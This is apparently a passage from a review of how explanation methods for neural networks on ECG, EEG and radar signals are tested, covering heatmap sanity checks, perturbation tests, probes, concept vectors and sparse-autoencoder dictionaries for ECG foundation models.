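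The networks read one averaged heartbeat on eight leads, not the full ten-second recording, so the results don't cover networks that use the rhythm from beat to beat. Most of the 12 methods are described above or are close variants of those methods. Saliency is the absolute value of the gradient. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the ECG many times and averages the resulting gradient maps. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. DeepLift compares each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline input.

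### Comparing methods and retrained networks

To compare two methods, one computes both maps for the same network and the same ECG, and then correlates their scores a_i and b_i over all samples and leads:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means the maps have the same shape, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Arends and colleagues found high correlations only between methods that do nearly the same calculation, such as 0.96 between GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients. Correlations among Grad-CAM and related methods were mostly below 0.10, and methods from different families agreed little.

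Gradients and integrated gradients measure different things, so low agreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong. But it does mean a researcher can choose between different heatmaps. Krishna, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the black box*, applied three methods to a network that detects poor blood supply to the heart in emergency patients with chest pain. Every method highlighted clinically relevant regions, but the regions differed between methods. A team that used only one method would have had a convincing heatmap and missed the disagreement.

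In the comparison of retrained copies, the method, the ECG and the training data stay the same, and only the random starting weights differ. Arends and colleagues found mean correlations between the copies' heatmaps of 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. Guided Grad-CAM was lowest at 0.29 and SmoothGrad highest at 0.82. Averaged over methods, the correlation varied little by diagnosis, from 0.54 for low QRS voltage and a thickened ventricle to 0.62 for first-degree AV block.

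Arends and colleagues treat this instability as a flaw in the methods, citing the principle that networks which compute the same function should get the same map. But two networks can have the same AUROC without computing the same function. As Caraker and colleagues point out, they may rely on different but correlated inputs, in which case faithful maps should differ. Low consistency is therefore mainly a problem for researchers who want to learn about a disease from the maps. For a hospital checking one particular network, it could mean either that the maps are unfaithful or that the networks differ. High consistency doesn't establish that the maps are faithful either, because a program that marked the steepest parts of every ECG without consulting a network would score a perfect 1.

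### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed a test that would expose such a program. They compute a map for a trained network, replace the output layer's weights with random numbers, and compute the map again. They then randomise each earlier layer in turn until no learned weights remain. If the last map still resembles the first, the method can't be showing what the network learned. In a companion test, they shuffle the labels in the training data, train a second network until it has memorised them, and compare its maps with those of the network trained on the original labels.

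When image networks were given random weights, heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should, while those from Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of a bird stayed recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation had dropped to about zero, so a person looking at the maps could easily have missed how much they had changed. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which involves no network or training, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps.

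The test has drawn two main criticisms, both from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One is that noise passes it. A common way to compare the maps A and B from before and after randomisation is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Maps made of random numbers have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero and the method seems highly sensitive to the weights. A noisy method can therefore beat a more informative one.

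The other criticism concerns the intermediate steps, when only the top layers are random. The lower layers still respond to the same parts of the input. If they do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can use it, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of an image network and found that lakes, grass and skin stayed irrelevant while faces and outlines stayed relevant. Some similarity between the maps is therefore correct, and penalising it favours worse methods. Binder and colleagues also cite work in which integrated gradients passes the test once the comparison takes the sign of the scores into account.

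Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should depend on the weights, but object to using the test to rank methods. Their second criticism does not apply to the final step, when every layer is random. Arends and colleagues ran the test through to that step on one of their atrial fibrillation networks. For all 12 methods, the correlation with the original map fell within the first three steps, about as fast as the network's AUROC. For most methods it then reached roughly zero, but saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided backpropagation kept some correlation even when the whole network was random.

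SmoothGrad was the most consistent method across retrained networks, yet part of its map did not depend on training. The two results may have the same cause. Adebayo and colleagues show that gradient maps of a very simple convolutional network mostly trace edges, and the QRS complex is usually the sharpest edge in an ECG. Ten networks with the same design could all highlight the QRS complex in the same heartbeat partly because of that design, so a consistent map does not necessarily reflect what the network learned. Arends and colleagues randomised only one network, so it is unknown how much of the map is independent of training for other diagnoses.

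Results from photographs don't carry over to ECGs, so a developer can't cite a pass on photographs as evidence that a method works for a heart monitor. Plain gradients passed with photographs, but saliency, which is the same gradient without its sign, kept some correlation with ECGs. Guided Grad-CAM failed with photographs but passed with ECGs, where its correlation dropped to near zero.

### Perturbing the highest-scored samples

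Perturbation tests alter the signal instead of the network. One such test ranks the signal's samples by their heatmap scores, replaces the top few, runs the network again, and repeats with the next few. Performance should fall quickly if the network depends on the samples with the highest scores.

The result depends on what replaces the removed samples. Setting samples to zero leaves jumps in the ECG that no heart produces, and the network may fail because the input is strange, not because it lost useful information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reviews attempts to solve this problem. In one, researchers retrained the network on the altered data and found that several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking. But retraining produces a different network, which can learn to use whatever information remains. Later tests fill the gaps with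 realistic values. Results also depend on the size of the altered pieces and on whether researchers measure the score for the predicted class or the correct one.

Arends and colleagues replaced the samples that each method scored highest, 1% at a time, with values interpolated from neighbouring samples plus a little noise. After 30 steps, the AUROC was about 0.50, or chance, for SmoothGrad, about 0.65 for saliency, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP, and about 0.75 for most other methods. For Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the network still performed well without the samples that Grad-CAM had scored highest. This is a problem for ECG research, where Grad-CAM is popular. Grad-CAM's map is also coarse in time, and it can't show differences between leads in a network like this one, which mixes them in its first layer.

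SmoothGrad therefore did best on a test of faithfulness after doing poorly on weight randomisation. Binder and colleagues found a similar conflict with photographs, where Guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation but beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when they covered parts of the image. For ECGs, both results could hold if the trained network relies on the QRS complex and a random network of the same design also produces a map that highlights it. A useful control would repeat the perturbation with the randomised network's map, or with a fixed rule that removes the QRS complex first. If the AUROC fell almost as fast, the trained network's map would have added little.

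The interpolation may also bias comparisons between methods. At 500 samples per second, the two neighbours of an isolated sample nearly determine its value, so interpolation almost restores the original value and the main change is the added noise. Interpolation therefore removes a wave if a method scores the whole wave highly, but mostly just makes the trace noisier if the high scores are scattered. A steep fall in AUROC could reflect lost information when whole waves are removed and sensitivity to noise when scattered samples are replaced.

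### When the map agrees with the textbook

Several ECG studies had more favourable results, finding relevance where a cardiologist would look. In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) examined a network that other researchers had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. They used Chinese recordings from 200 people with atrial fibrillation, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 with normal ECGs, and averaged the integrated-gradients maps beat by beat. For left bundle branch block, which widens the QRS complex, relevance was highest on that complex. P waves are missing in atrial fibrillation, and the P waves of healthy people had strongly negative scores for it, meaning that they counted against the diagnosis. A German data set gave similar results.

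Wagner and colleagues averaged saliency maps over the 100 ECGs that their network scored highest for each diagnosis. A thickened left ventricle produces larger voltages. One standard rule for detecting it adds the height of the R wave (the upward spike of the QRS complex) in lead V5 to the depth of the S wave (the downward spike after it) in V1, and flags sums above 3.5 millivolts. For this diagnosis, both network designs they tested had their highest relevance on the R waves in V5, V1 and V6. The maps showed little relevance on the S wave, so they matched about half of the rule.

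Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026) combined a comparison of this kind with computational tests in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*. In their network for classifying single heartbeats, the QRS complex received 61.4% of the relevance, the P wave 19.7% and the T wave 14.2%. Removing the top-scored 20% of features cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random removal. After they randomised the weights, the correlation between the new heatmaps and the originals fell to 0.18.

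These checks make it unlikely that the maps are pure noise, but random removal is a weak baseline. Much of an ECG is the nearly flat line between waves, and removing pieces of it should have little effect. The 61.4% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the relevance an untrained network would give the QRS complex.

Wagner and colleagues' own sanity check shows that relevance on the QRS complex can be misleading. They trained networks to measure the height of the P wave, R wave or T wave in each lead, so they knew roughly where a correct map should show relevance. Integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM all tended to put the most relevance on the R wave, even when the network was measuring the P or T wave. Some relevance there may be correct, because the networks may have used the R wave to find their place in the beat. Still, any of these three methods could highlight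 the QRS complex in a diagnostic network's heatmap, whatever the network was measuring.

Saliency was the only one of the four methods whose relevance peaked in the right segment for all three waves and both network designs. A map that only traced edges would instead have peaked at the QRS complex every time. This suggests that saliency maps reflect partly what the network learned and partly its design, which fits the partial correlation that Arends and colleagues found.

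Agreement with textbooks is therefore stronger evidence when the map changes with the diagnosis in a way that the signal's shape doesn't predict. Bender and colleagues' result for P waves is an example, because the P wave is small and smooth and its negative score fits the medical rule. Their result for the R wave in atrial fibrillation is weaker evidence, and they say they can't tell whether the network used the wave's shape or the irregular spacing between beats. Arends and colleagues make a similar point about the T wave, where a highlight could reflect its height, its shape or the length of the QT interval.

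Averages can also hide failures in individual patients. In single recordings, Bender and colleagues found that relevance often fell on noise and baseline drift, mainly in cases of atrial fibrillation that the network had missed. In one recording, the network made the right diagnosis even though the relevance was concentrated on an artifact. Integrated gradients and several versions of LRP also gave different maps for the same recording.

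*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps with the segments that two experts marked as important in 20 ECGs. The researchers measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the expert-marked and heatmap-highlighted areas, divided by the combined size of those areas. Ordinary ECG heatmaps scored 0.47. Maps projected onto a three-dimensional path of the heart's activation scored 0.56, although the researchers had chosen the method and cut-off that gave the best score on the same 20 cases.

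The projected maps agreed better with the experts when the diagnoses differed (0.57) than when they matched (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that the network found the right region but drew the wrong conclusion. With 20 cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it might also arise if the overlap had little to do with the network's decision. A Dice score can't separate these explanations, because it measures plausibility. If a network relied on a shortcut, an unfaithful map that highlighted the experts' region would score higher than a faithful one.

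### EEG signals with a known cause

Real data has no correct heatmap to compare against. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of image networks, describes building images in which only one feature predicts the label, so the correct heatmap is known. EEG researchers can do the same with simulated brain signals.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, placed artificial sources inside a detailed model of the head and calculated what 62 electrodes would record during one second. They created three tasks. In the timing task, a brief deflection appeared at about 60, 500 or 900 milliseconds, and a fourth class differed in where in the brain the signal arose. In the frequency task, a burst of activity fell into one of four bands between 3 and 58 Hz. In the spatial task, the two classes differed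 in which part of the scalp picked up the activity. Adding increasing amounts of noise reduced the network's accuracy from 99.5% to 73.7% on the timing task and from 98.0% to 42.0% on the frequency task.

They tested 12 methods. For the timing and frequency tasks, the score was the share of a map's relevance that fell inside the true region T:

$$\text{relevance mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in T}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

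DeepLift came first in both, closely followed by LRP and gradient times input. Grad-CAM located the activity poorly in time, but it was among the best at showing the distribution over the scalp, as long as the noise was moderate. Its variant Grad-CAM++ was the worst overall.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal then randomised weights and labels, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. Saliency maps often highlighted the right place, but they stayed very similar after either change. A map can evidently highlight the true cause for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, for instance because a strong deflection stands out from the background. Saliency was also the most common method in the 33 EEG studies with explanations that they had reviewed. DeepLift, LRP and gradient times input did well on both accuracy and randomisation, and they recommend DeepLift or LRP for general use.

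This is the best available evidence for choosing a method for EEG, but it covers only a small convolutional network and clean, artificial causes. The simulated signals contain no eye blinks, muscle tension or loose electrodes, which users would most want a heatmap to expose. The ranking also conflicts with Wagner and colleagues' choice of saliency over LRP for ECGs. The two studies used different signals, networks and scores, and nobody has shown which of these differences explains the conflict.

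Foundation models for EEG are transformers or other designs that differ a lot from that small network. Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, built a common framework for applying six attribution methods to models such as BIOT, LaBraM and EEGMamba, using recordings from people with depression and a collection of normal and abnormal clinical EEGs. To test a map, they mask the highest-scored features step by step and average the drop in the model's confidence:

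$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

where x^(k) is the recording after k steps of masking. They also measure how far the methods agree. They report that the maps fit known brain markers and also reveal possible reliance on artifacts. The recordings are real, so the true cause is unknown and the objections to perturbation tests and textbook agreement apply here too.

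Their framework then passes the maps to a large language model, which writes a report for a clinician and uses its medical knowledge to relate the highlighted channels and rhythms to physiology. This could make the maps harder to check, because a language model with medical knowledge of the rhythms neurologists associate with depression can write a sensible paragraph about almost any map, including one from a randomised network. An easy test of whether the reports depend on what the EEG model learned would be to give the language model maps from a randomised network without labelling them as random.

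### Radar heatmaps

Researchers often judge SAR heatmaps by how they look. In *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced MS-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. They trained a network on 3,200 satellite radar images of container ships, bulk carriers, oil tankers and aircraft, then compared six heatmap methods by eye on 14 images. They preferred MS-CAM because its maps covered nearly the whole target and showed details such as bows, sterns and the pipelines on tankers. They also drew boxes around the brightest part of the map to test whether it could locate the target, and found that the best brightness cut-off varied from image to image. They did not test the maps by randomising the network's weights or perturbing pixels.

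The way MS-CAM works makes this a serious gap. It multiplies the network's internal maps by the radar image itself. Leaving aside changes of resolution, the result is

$$L=\max\Big(0,\; I\cdot\sum_k w_k\hat A_k\Big)$$

where I is the image scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Â_k are the internal maps and w_k their weights. A ship is much brighter than the sea around it, so the ship's outline and fittings will tend to show up in L even if the internal maps are vague. Adebayo and colleagues' bird remained visible for the same reason. Covering the target with fine detail is then partly a property of the photograph-like input, and says little about the network.

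The multiplication also hides any evidence in the black parts of the image, because I is zero there and so L is zero whatever the network does. A vehicle's radar shadow is black or nearly black, and *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) reports that shadows and spots of interference influence networks trained on the MSTAR vehicle images. MS-CAM would leave out a network's reliance on shadows, which would make its heatmaps look cleaner. Sun and colleagues criticize Grad-CAM for sometimes highlighting the background, but a faithful heatmap should highlight the background if the network uses it.

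The Shapley study goes beyond appearance by scoring its maps on two computed measures, fidelity and sensitivity, as well as on a subjective scale from 1 to 10. The subjective scale has the same weakness as a Dice score, and is harder to justify for radar, where people have poor intuitions about what a network could be using. Weight randomisation would suit SAR well because it requires no expert opinion, no realistic replacement for missing pixels and no knowledge of what the target was. Another test, which MS-CAM would fail because of how it is constructed, uses simulated data. A developer could generate pairs of radar images that differ only in the target's shadow, train a network to tell them apart, and check whether the heatmap marks the shadow.

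## What the hidden layers encode

A heatmap explains only a single output, even if it passes every test. To learn what a foundation model's shared layers encode, researchers run thousands of recordings through the network, store the values those layers produce, and look for patterns that match something a cardiologist, neurologist or radar engineer can name.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the hidden values of a network whose own weights they leave unchanged. If h(x) is the list of hidden values for recording *x*, the usual probe for a yes-or-no property is

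$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the offset *b*, using recordings with known answers. If the probe then predicts the property well in new patients, the layer encodes the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, trained probes on all six layers of CSFM, an ECG foundation model pretrained on signals from about 1.7 million people. The AUROC for detecting left bundle branch block rose from 0.962 at the first layer to 0.984 at the last. For premature ventricular complexes, early extra beats that start in the ventricles, it rose from 0.743 to 0.915. Bundle branch block changes the shape of every beat, so a probe can detect it even at the first layer, where the signal has barely been processed. An extra beat is premature only relative to its neighbours, which probably explains why detection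 of these beats improves more in the later layers.

The result for the first layer also shows a weakness of probes. If a property is plain in the signal, a probe may find it even in a network with random weights, so an accurate probe doesn't show that training put the property there. Nor does it show that the network uses the property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require. Similarly, a probe might recover a patient's age from a network that detects atrial fibrillation, even if age doesn't affect the network's output. Testing whether the network uses a property requires changing that information in the layer and checking whether the output changes.

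A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the layer may hold the property in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or pretraining may have discarded it. Aquilué-Llorens, Puigseslloses and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks*, studied how EEG networks lose information when they learn by reconstructing the signal. The usual training error is the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, and leaving out a wave of amplitude A adds A²/2 to it. Omitting a 20-microvolt alpha wave would add 200, and omitting a 2-microvolt gamma wave would add 2, so reconstructing the alpha wave correctly reduces the error a hundred times as much.

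They tested this with artificial EEGs for four stages between health and Alzheimer's disease. In one set, an alpha rhythm slowed from 12 to 8 Hz across the stages, and in another a faster rhythm slowed from 32 to 28 Hz. The networks captured the slowing of the alpha rhythm but were biased against high frequencies. Probes and other analyses of a layer cannot recover information that the layer has lost. Allowing more hidden values reduced the bias but made the representation less compact.

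### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is a direction in a hidden layer that leads from recordings without some concept to recordings with it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method for photographs. One trains a linear classifier to separate the hidden values of the two sets and takes its weights as the vector v_C. So far this is just a probe. The new step is to check whether the network's output changes along that direction. If g is the part of the network after the layer, the sensitivity for recording *x* is

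$$S_C(x)=\nabla g(h(x))\cdot v_C$$

A positive S_C means that moving the hidden values slightly towards the concept raises the score. Researchers usually report the share of a class's examples for which S_C is positive. A high share is better evidence that the network uses the concept than an accurate probe is, because it depends on the network's own output. But S_C is still a slope, so, like gradient heatmaps, it can miss what the network uses when the network is already certain.

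It's also easy to get the direction wrong. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the vector can depend strongly on the examples that stand for "not the concept", which researchers usually pick rather arbitrarily. Suppose a layer has two hidden values, and the vector is the average for the concept examples minus the average for the others. ECGs with a pacemaker average (2, 1). The vector is (2, 1) if the others are ordinary outpatients, whose ECGs average (0, 0), but (0, 1) if they are patients of the same age as the pacemaker group, whose ECGs average (2, 0). The first hidden value had more to do with age than with pacemakers, so the vector (2, 1) would have made the network look sensitive to pacemakers when it was partly responding to age.

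*FastCAV* (2025), a faster way to compute these vectors, follows the convention that a network hasn't sufficiently learned a concept if the classifier separates the two sets poorly. That conclusion is too strong, for the same reason that it is too strong for failed probes. Both methods also require someone to name the concept and collect labelled examples, so they can't reveal a feature nobody thought of.

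### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can study a layer's hidden values without naming concepts, by looking at the recordings that make each value large. The results are usually confusing because a single value tends to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions.

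Three features can share two hidden values, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$a=(1,\,0),\qquad b=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad c=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

If only the first feature is present, the hidden values are (1, 0). Taking their dot product with each direction gives 1 for *a* and −½ for *b* and *c*, and setting the negative results to zero recovers the correct values (1, 0, 0). If all three features are equally present, they cancel to (0, 0) and can't be recovered. The arrangement therefore works only when few features occur together. This is plausible for ECGs, since most patients have only a few of the many possible abnormalities. The first hidden value responds to all three features, so it has no clear meaning on its own.

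A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a second, small network that rewrites a layer's hidden values *h* as a longer list *z* in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs *h* from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry *j* has a direction d_j, and these directions form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². An older version, given in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), uses a penalty λ‖z‖₁ on the total size of the entries instead of a fixed *k*. *Position* (2025), a paper on using these dictionaries to discover unknown concepts, explains that z can be longer than h because the restriction is on how many entries are active at once.

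A low reconstruction error shows that a few directions at a time are enough to rebuild the layer, but not that the network itself computes with those directions. Hu and colleagues point out that such a decomposition isn't unique. The error also doesn't show what an entry stands for, so researchers have to establish that by comparing each entry's activity with diagnoses and measurements.

### A dictionary for an ECG model

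CADENCE is a dictionary of this kind for CSFM. CSFM divides each of the twelve leads into pieces of a tenth of a second, which gives 1,200 tokens per ECG, each with 768 hidden values. Duan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 8,192 entries on about nine million tokens from 150,000 ECGs in the public MIMIC-IV-ECG collection, with an average of 128 entries active per token. The dictionary reproduced 96.8% of the variance in the last layer's hidden values, and about a fifth of its entries stayed inactive. A dictionary four times as large reproduced the layer hardly any better, and 70% of its entries stayed inactive.

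They then looked for the single entry that best detected each diagnosis in about 15,000 ECGs from other patients, and did the same with the 768 raw dimensions. The average AUROC over 16 diagnostic findings was 0.88 for the best entry and 0.78 for the best raw dimension. For abnormal durations of the QRS complex, the QT interval and the PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the QRS complex), the averages were 0.90 for the best entry and 0.83 for the best raw dimension.

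| Finding | Best raw dimension | Best dictionary entry | Probe on all raw dimensions | Probe on all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sinus rhythm | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.910 | 0.954 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.891 | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.797 | 0.969 | 0.980 | 0.988 |
| Premature ventricular complexes | 0.805 | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.946 |
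| Low QRS voltage | 0.654 | 0.712 | 0.870 | 0.874 |
| Thickened left ventricle | 0.631 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.875 |

For right bundle branch block, one dictionary entry does nearly as well as a probe on the whole layer, so the dictionary has collected in a single entry information that was spread across the raw dimensions. It hasn't done so for a thickened left ventricle or low QRS voltage, probably because CSFM rescales every lead to the same overall size before processing it. Doctors recognise both conditions largely by the absolute voltage, which rescaling removes, so the network can only detect them through other signs that tend to accompany them. An entry named "thickened left ventricle" would therefore be a poor guide to that diagnosis.

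The comparison favours the entries in two ways. First, Duan and colleagues chose both the best entry and the best dimension on the test ECGs, and there were ten times as many entries to choose from. With this many ECGs, luck can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.797 and 0.969. Second, and this may matter more, they scored each ECG by an entry's largest value across the 1,200 tokens, but for the raw probes they averaged each dimension over the tokens. Averaging dilutes a single extra beat in ten seconds, so part of the improvement from 0.915 to 0.946 for premature complexes could come from taking the maximum. A probe on the maxima of the raw dimensions would show whether it does.

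The diagnoses used as ground truth were also keywords from reports that the ECG machines had written automatically. The transfer test is better in this respect because cardiologists labelled its data, the PTB-XL collection, which was recorded in another country on different machines. Without retraining, the best entries averaged 0.825 across PTB-XL's diagnostic groups, compared with 0.720 for the best raw dimensions.

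Some entries are active where it makes medical sense. The one for premature complexes responds to the early, wide beat and the pause after it, but not to the normal beats around them. The one for slow rhythm responds to the long flat stretches between beats. A heatmap highlighting those stretches would have puzzled a cardiologist. The entry is easier to interpret because it responds to them consistently, and only in patients with slow hearts.

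Duan and colleagues also found that related diagnoses have similar patterns of entries, with a similarity of 0.81 between atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter. They treat this as structure the network discovered, but they computed each pattern by averaging over all ECGs with the diagnosis, so two diagnoses that often occur in the same ECGs will look similar whatever the network has learned. Bundle branch block and a wide QRS complex, another pair they highlight, overlap almost by definition.

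The ablation test used linear readouts trained on the layer to predict left bundle branch block, wide QRS complex, age and death within a year. For each readout, the test set the entry that contributed most to zero in 80 ECGs and measured the change in the score before its conversion to a probability. The score fell by 0.62 for bundle branch block, 0.40 for wide QRS, 0.36 for age and 0.27 for death. Removing a random entry, or the entry for atrial fibrillation, had no effect.

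This sounds like strong causal evidence, but simple arithmetic predicts most of it. If the readout is u·h plus a constant, removing entry *j* changes the score by

$$-z_j\,(u\cdot d_j)$$

which is minus the contribution they used to choose the entry. An entry picked for its large contribution must produce a large drop, and the atrial fibrillation entry, which they picked because its direction was at right angles to the readout, must produce none. What the test does measure is how much one entry carries, and that is modest. A drop of 0.62 would take a patient from a 95% probability of bundle branch block to 91%. Also, the readouts were the researchers' own, so the test doesn't show how CSFM uses the entries.

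Duan and colleagues named entries in bulk by having a language model describe where in the beat each one was active. The model then predicted the entry's activity in new ECGs from the description alone, and the median rank correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65. This is a much better check than asking whether a description sounds right, but it covers only the easier entries. The team excluded entries that were rare, nearly always active or spread over many leads, which left 2,991 of the 8,192, and tested a random thousand of those. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model to label entries, in a dictionary built for networks that read intensive-care records (laboratory values and vital signs, not waveforms). Four clinicians judged the dictionary clinically plausible, but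 such ratings can't show whether the labels describe the entries accurately.

### Six ECG models and 450 dictionaries

If a dictionary reveals what a model has learned, training it again should give roughly the same entries. Duan's ECG-InterpBench, which shares two authors with CADENCE, tests this with 450 sparse autoencoders. They cover six ECG foundation models, including CSFM and HuBERT-ECG, at five depths, with five dictionary sizes from 768 to 24,576 entries and three random starting points. The models' layers are all the same size, so the dictionary sizes are also the same across models.

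The benchmark separately measures how well a dictionary reconstructs the layer, how strongly its best single entry correlates with each of 49 ECG measurements (such as heart rate or QRS duration), and how consistently the entries recur across training runs with different random seeds. In the table, the reconstruction column averages over all dictionary sizes, and the other columns give average correlations for dictionaries of 6,144 entries.

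| Model | Variance reconstructed | All raw dimensions | Best raw dimension | Best dictionary entry | Best random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 | 0.764 | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| CSFM | 0.964 | 0.651 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 | 0.766 | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 | 0.726 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 | 0.665 | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
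| ST-MEM | 0.916 | 0.725 | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 |

HuBERT-ECG has the best reconstruction but the weakest single entries. ECG-JEPA has the strongest single entries, and ECG-FM's recur best. So no model is the most interpretable overall, and a hospital can learn little from the reconstruction figure alone about whether anyone can read the entries. Repeating the analysis on 100,000 MIMIC-IV-ECG recordings gave the same leader on each measure.

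The table also contradicts CADENCE. In all six models, the best raw dimension tracks the measurements better than the best dictionary entry does. For CSFM, the raw dimension scores 0.301 and the entry 0.266, whereas CADENCE found that entries did better for the same model on PTB-XL, also with 49 measurements. The benchmark used a stricter procedure, choosing entries and dimensions on training ECGs and scoring them on others. It also trained its dictionaries on only about 15,000 ECGs, while CADENCE used ten times as many and its dictionary could respond to brief events in single tokens. Any of these differences might explain the reversal, but nobody has yet tested which one does. Until then, the claim that dictionary entries are cleaner than raw dimensions holds for CADENCE's procedure and not for ECG models in general.

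A more serious problem is that dictionary entries recur poorly from one training run to another. The benchmark takes up to 256 of the most active entries from each of two runs, pairs them to make their directions as similar as possible, and measures the cosine between the paired directions, which is 1 for identical directions. Even for ECG-FM, the average was only 0.37 higher than with random pairing. If a hospital documents entry 5,530 as a detector of premature complexes, that description applies to one trained dictionary, and a new run may contain no closely similar entry.

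The space that the entries span together is more stable, with overlaps of 0.70 to 0.78 on the MIMIC recordings. This is well above chance, since two random sets of 256 directions in 768 dimensions would overlap by about a third on the usual measure. Hu and colleagues cite a similar pattern elsewhere and suggest that the stable explanation may lie in the space rather than in single features. That would be inconvenient for doctors, who can name a single entry but would struggle to name a 256-dimensional space.

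The benchmark also includes a fairer intervention test than CADENCE's ablations. For each measurement, it changes either five dictionary entries or five raw dimensions until a readout of that measurement moves by a set amount, then checks how far the readouts of unrelated measurements move. The unwanted movement was 0.7 to 1.1 times the intended movement with dictionary entries, compared with 1.3 to 2.1 times with raw dimensions. Dictionary entries are clearly more selective, but using them to change one readout still shifts unrelated readouts by roughly as much. Only five of the six models qualified for the test, with 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements each.

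### Units and clusters in ECG classifiers

Other researchers examine a classifier's own units directly, without a dictionary. Concept relevance propagation is a variant of LRP, the method that passes relevance backwards from the output. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one unit, sets that of all others to zero, and continues back to the signal. The heatmap shows what that unit contributed to the diagnosis. Researchers can also collect the recordings in which the unit mattered most.

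*Distilling knowledge from AI models used to detect heart conditions* (Wolff, Ammar and Demler, 2026) applied the method to a network that detects atrial fibrillation with an AUROC of 0.96. The researchers kept only the 25 most relevant units in the final layer, less than 0.5% of the total, and the AUROC didn't fall, which shows that the method can find units that suffice for the task. But a clinical expert found that many units in the middle of the network combined several medical concepts, as superposition would predict. The researchers had also trained this network to imitate an existing model, which may arrange its units differently.

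*Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters* (Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025) groups time steps instead of units, sorting them into 20 clusters by their hidden values in the last three blocks of a convolutional network. Colouring the ECG by cluster shows which parts of the trace the network represents similarly. In normal ECGs, three of the clusters correspond to the start, peak and end of the T wave, although the network was not trained to identify waves.

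They then trained a standard classifier on only 20 numbers per ECG, the share of the recording that fell into each cluster. It reached an AUROC of 0.77 for five diagnostic groups, compared with 0.79 for the network and 0.56 for the same type of classifier trained on the raw signal. The 20 numbers evidently keep most of the network's diagnostic information, although 0.79 is a modest AUROC.

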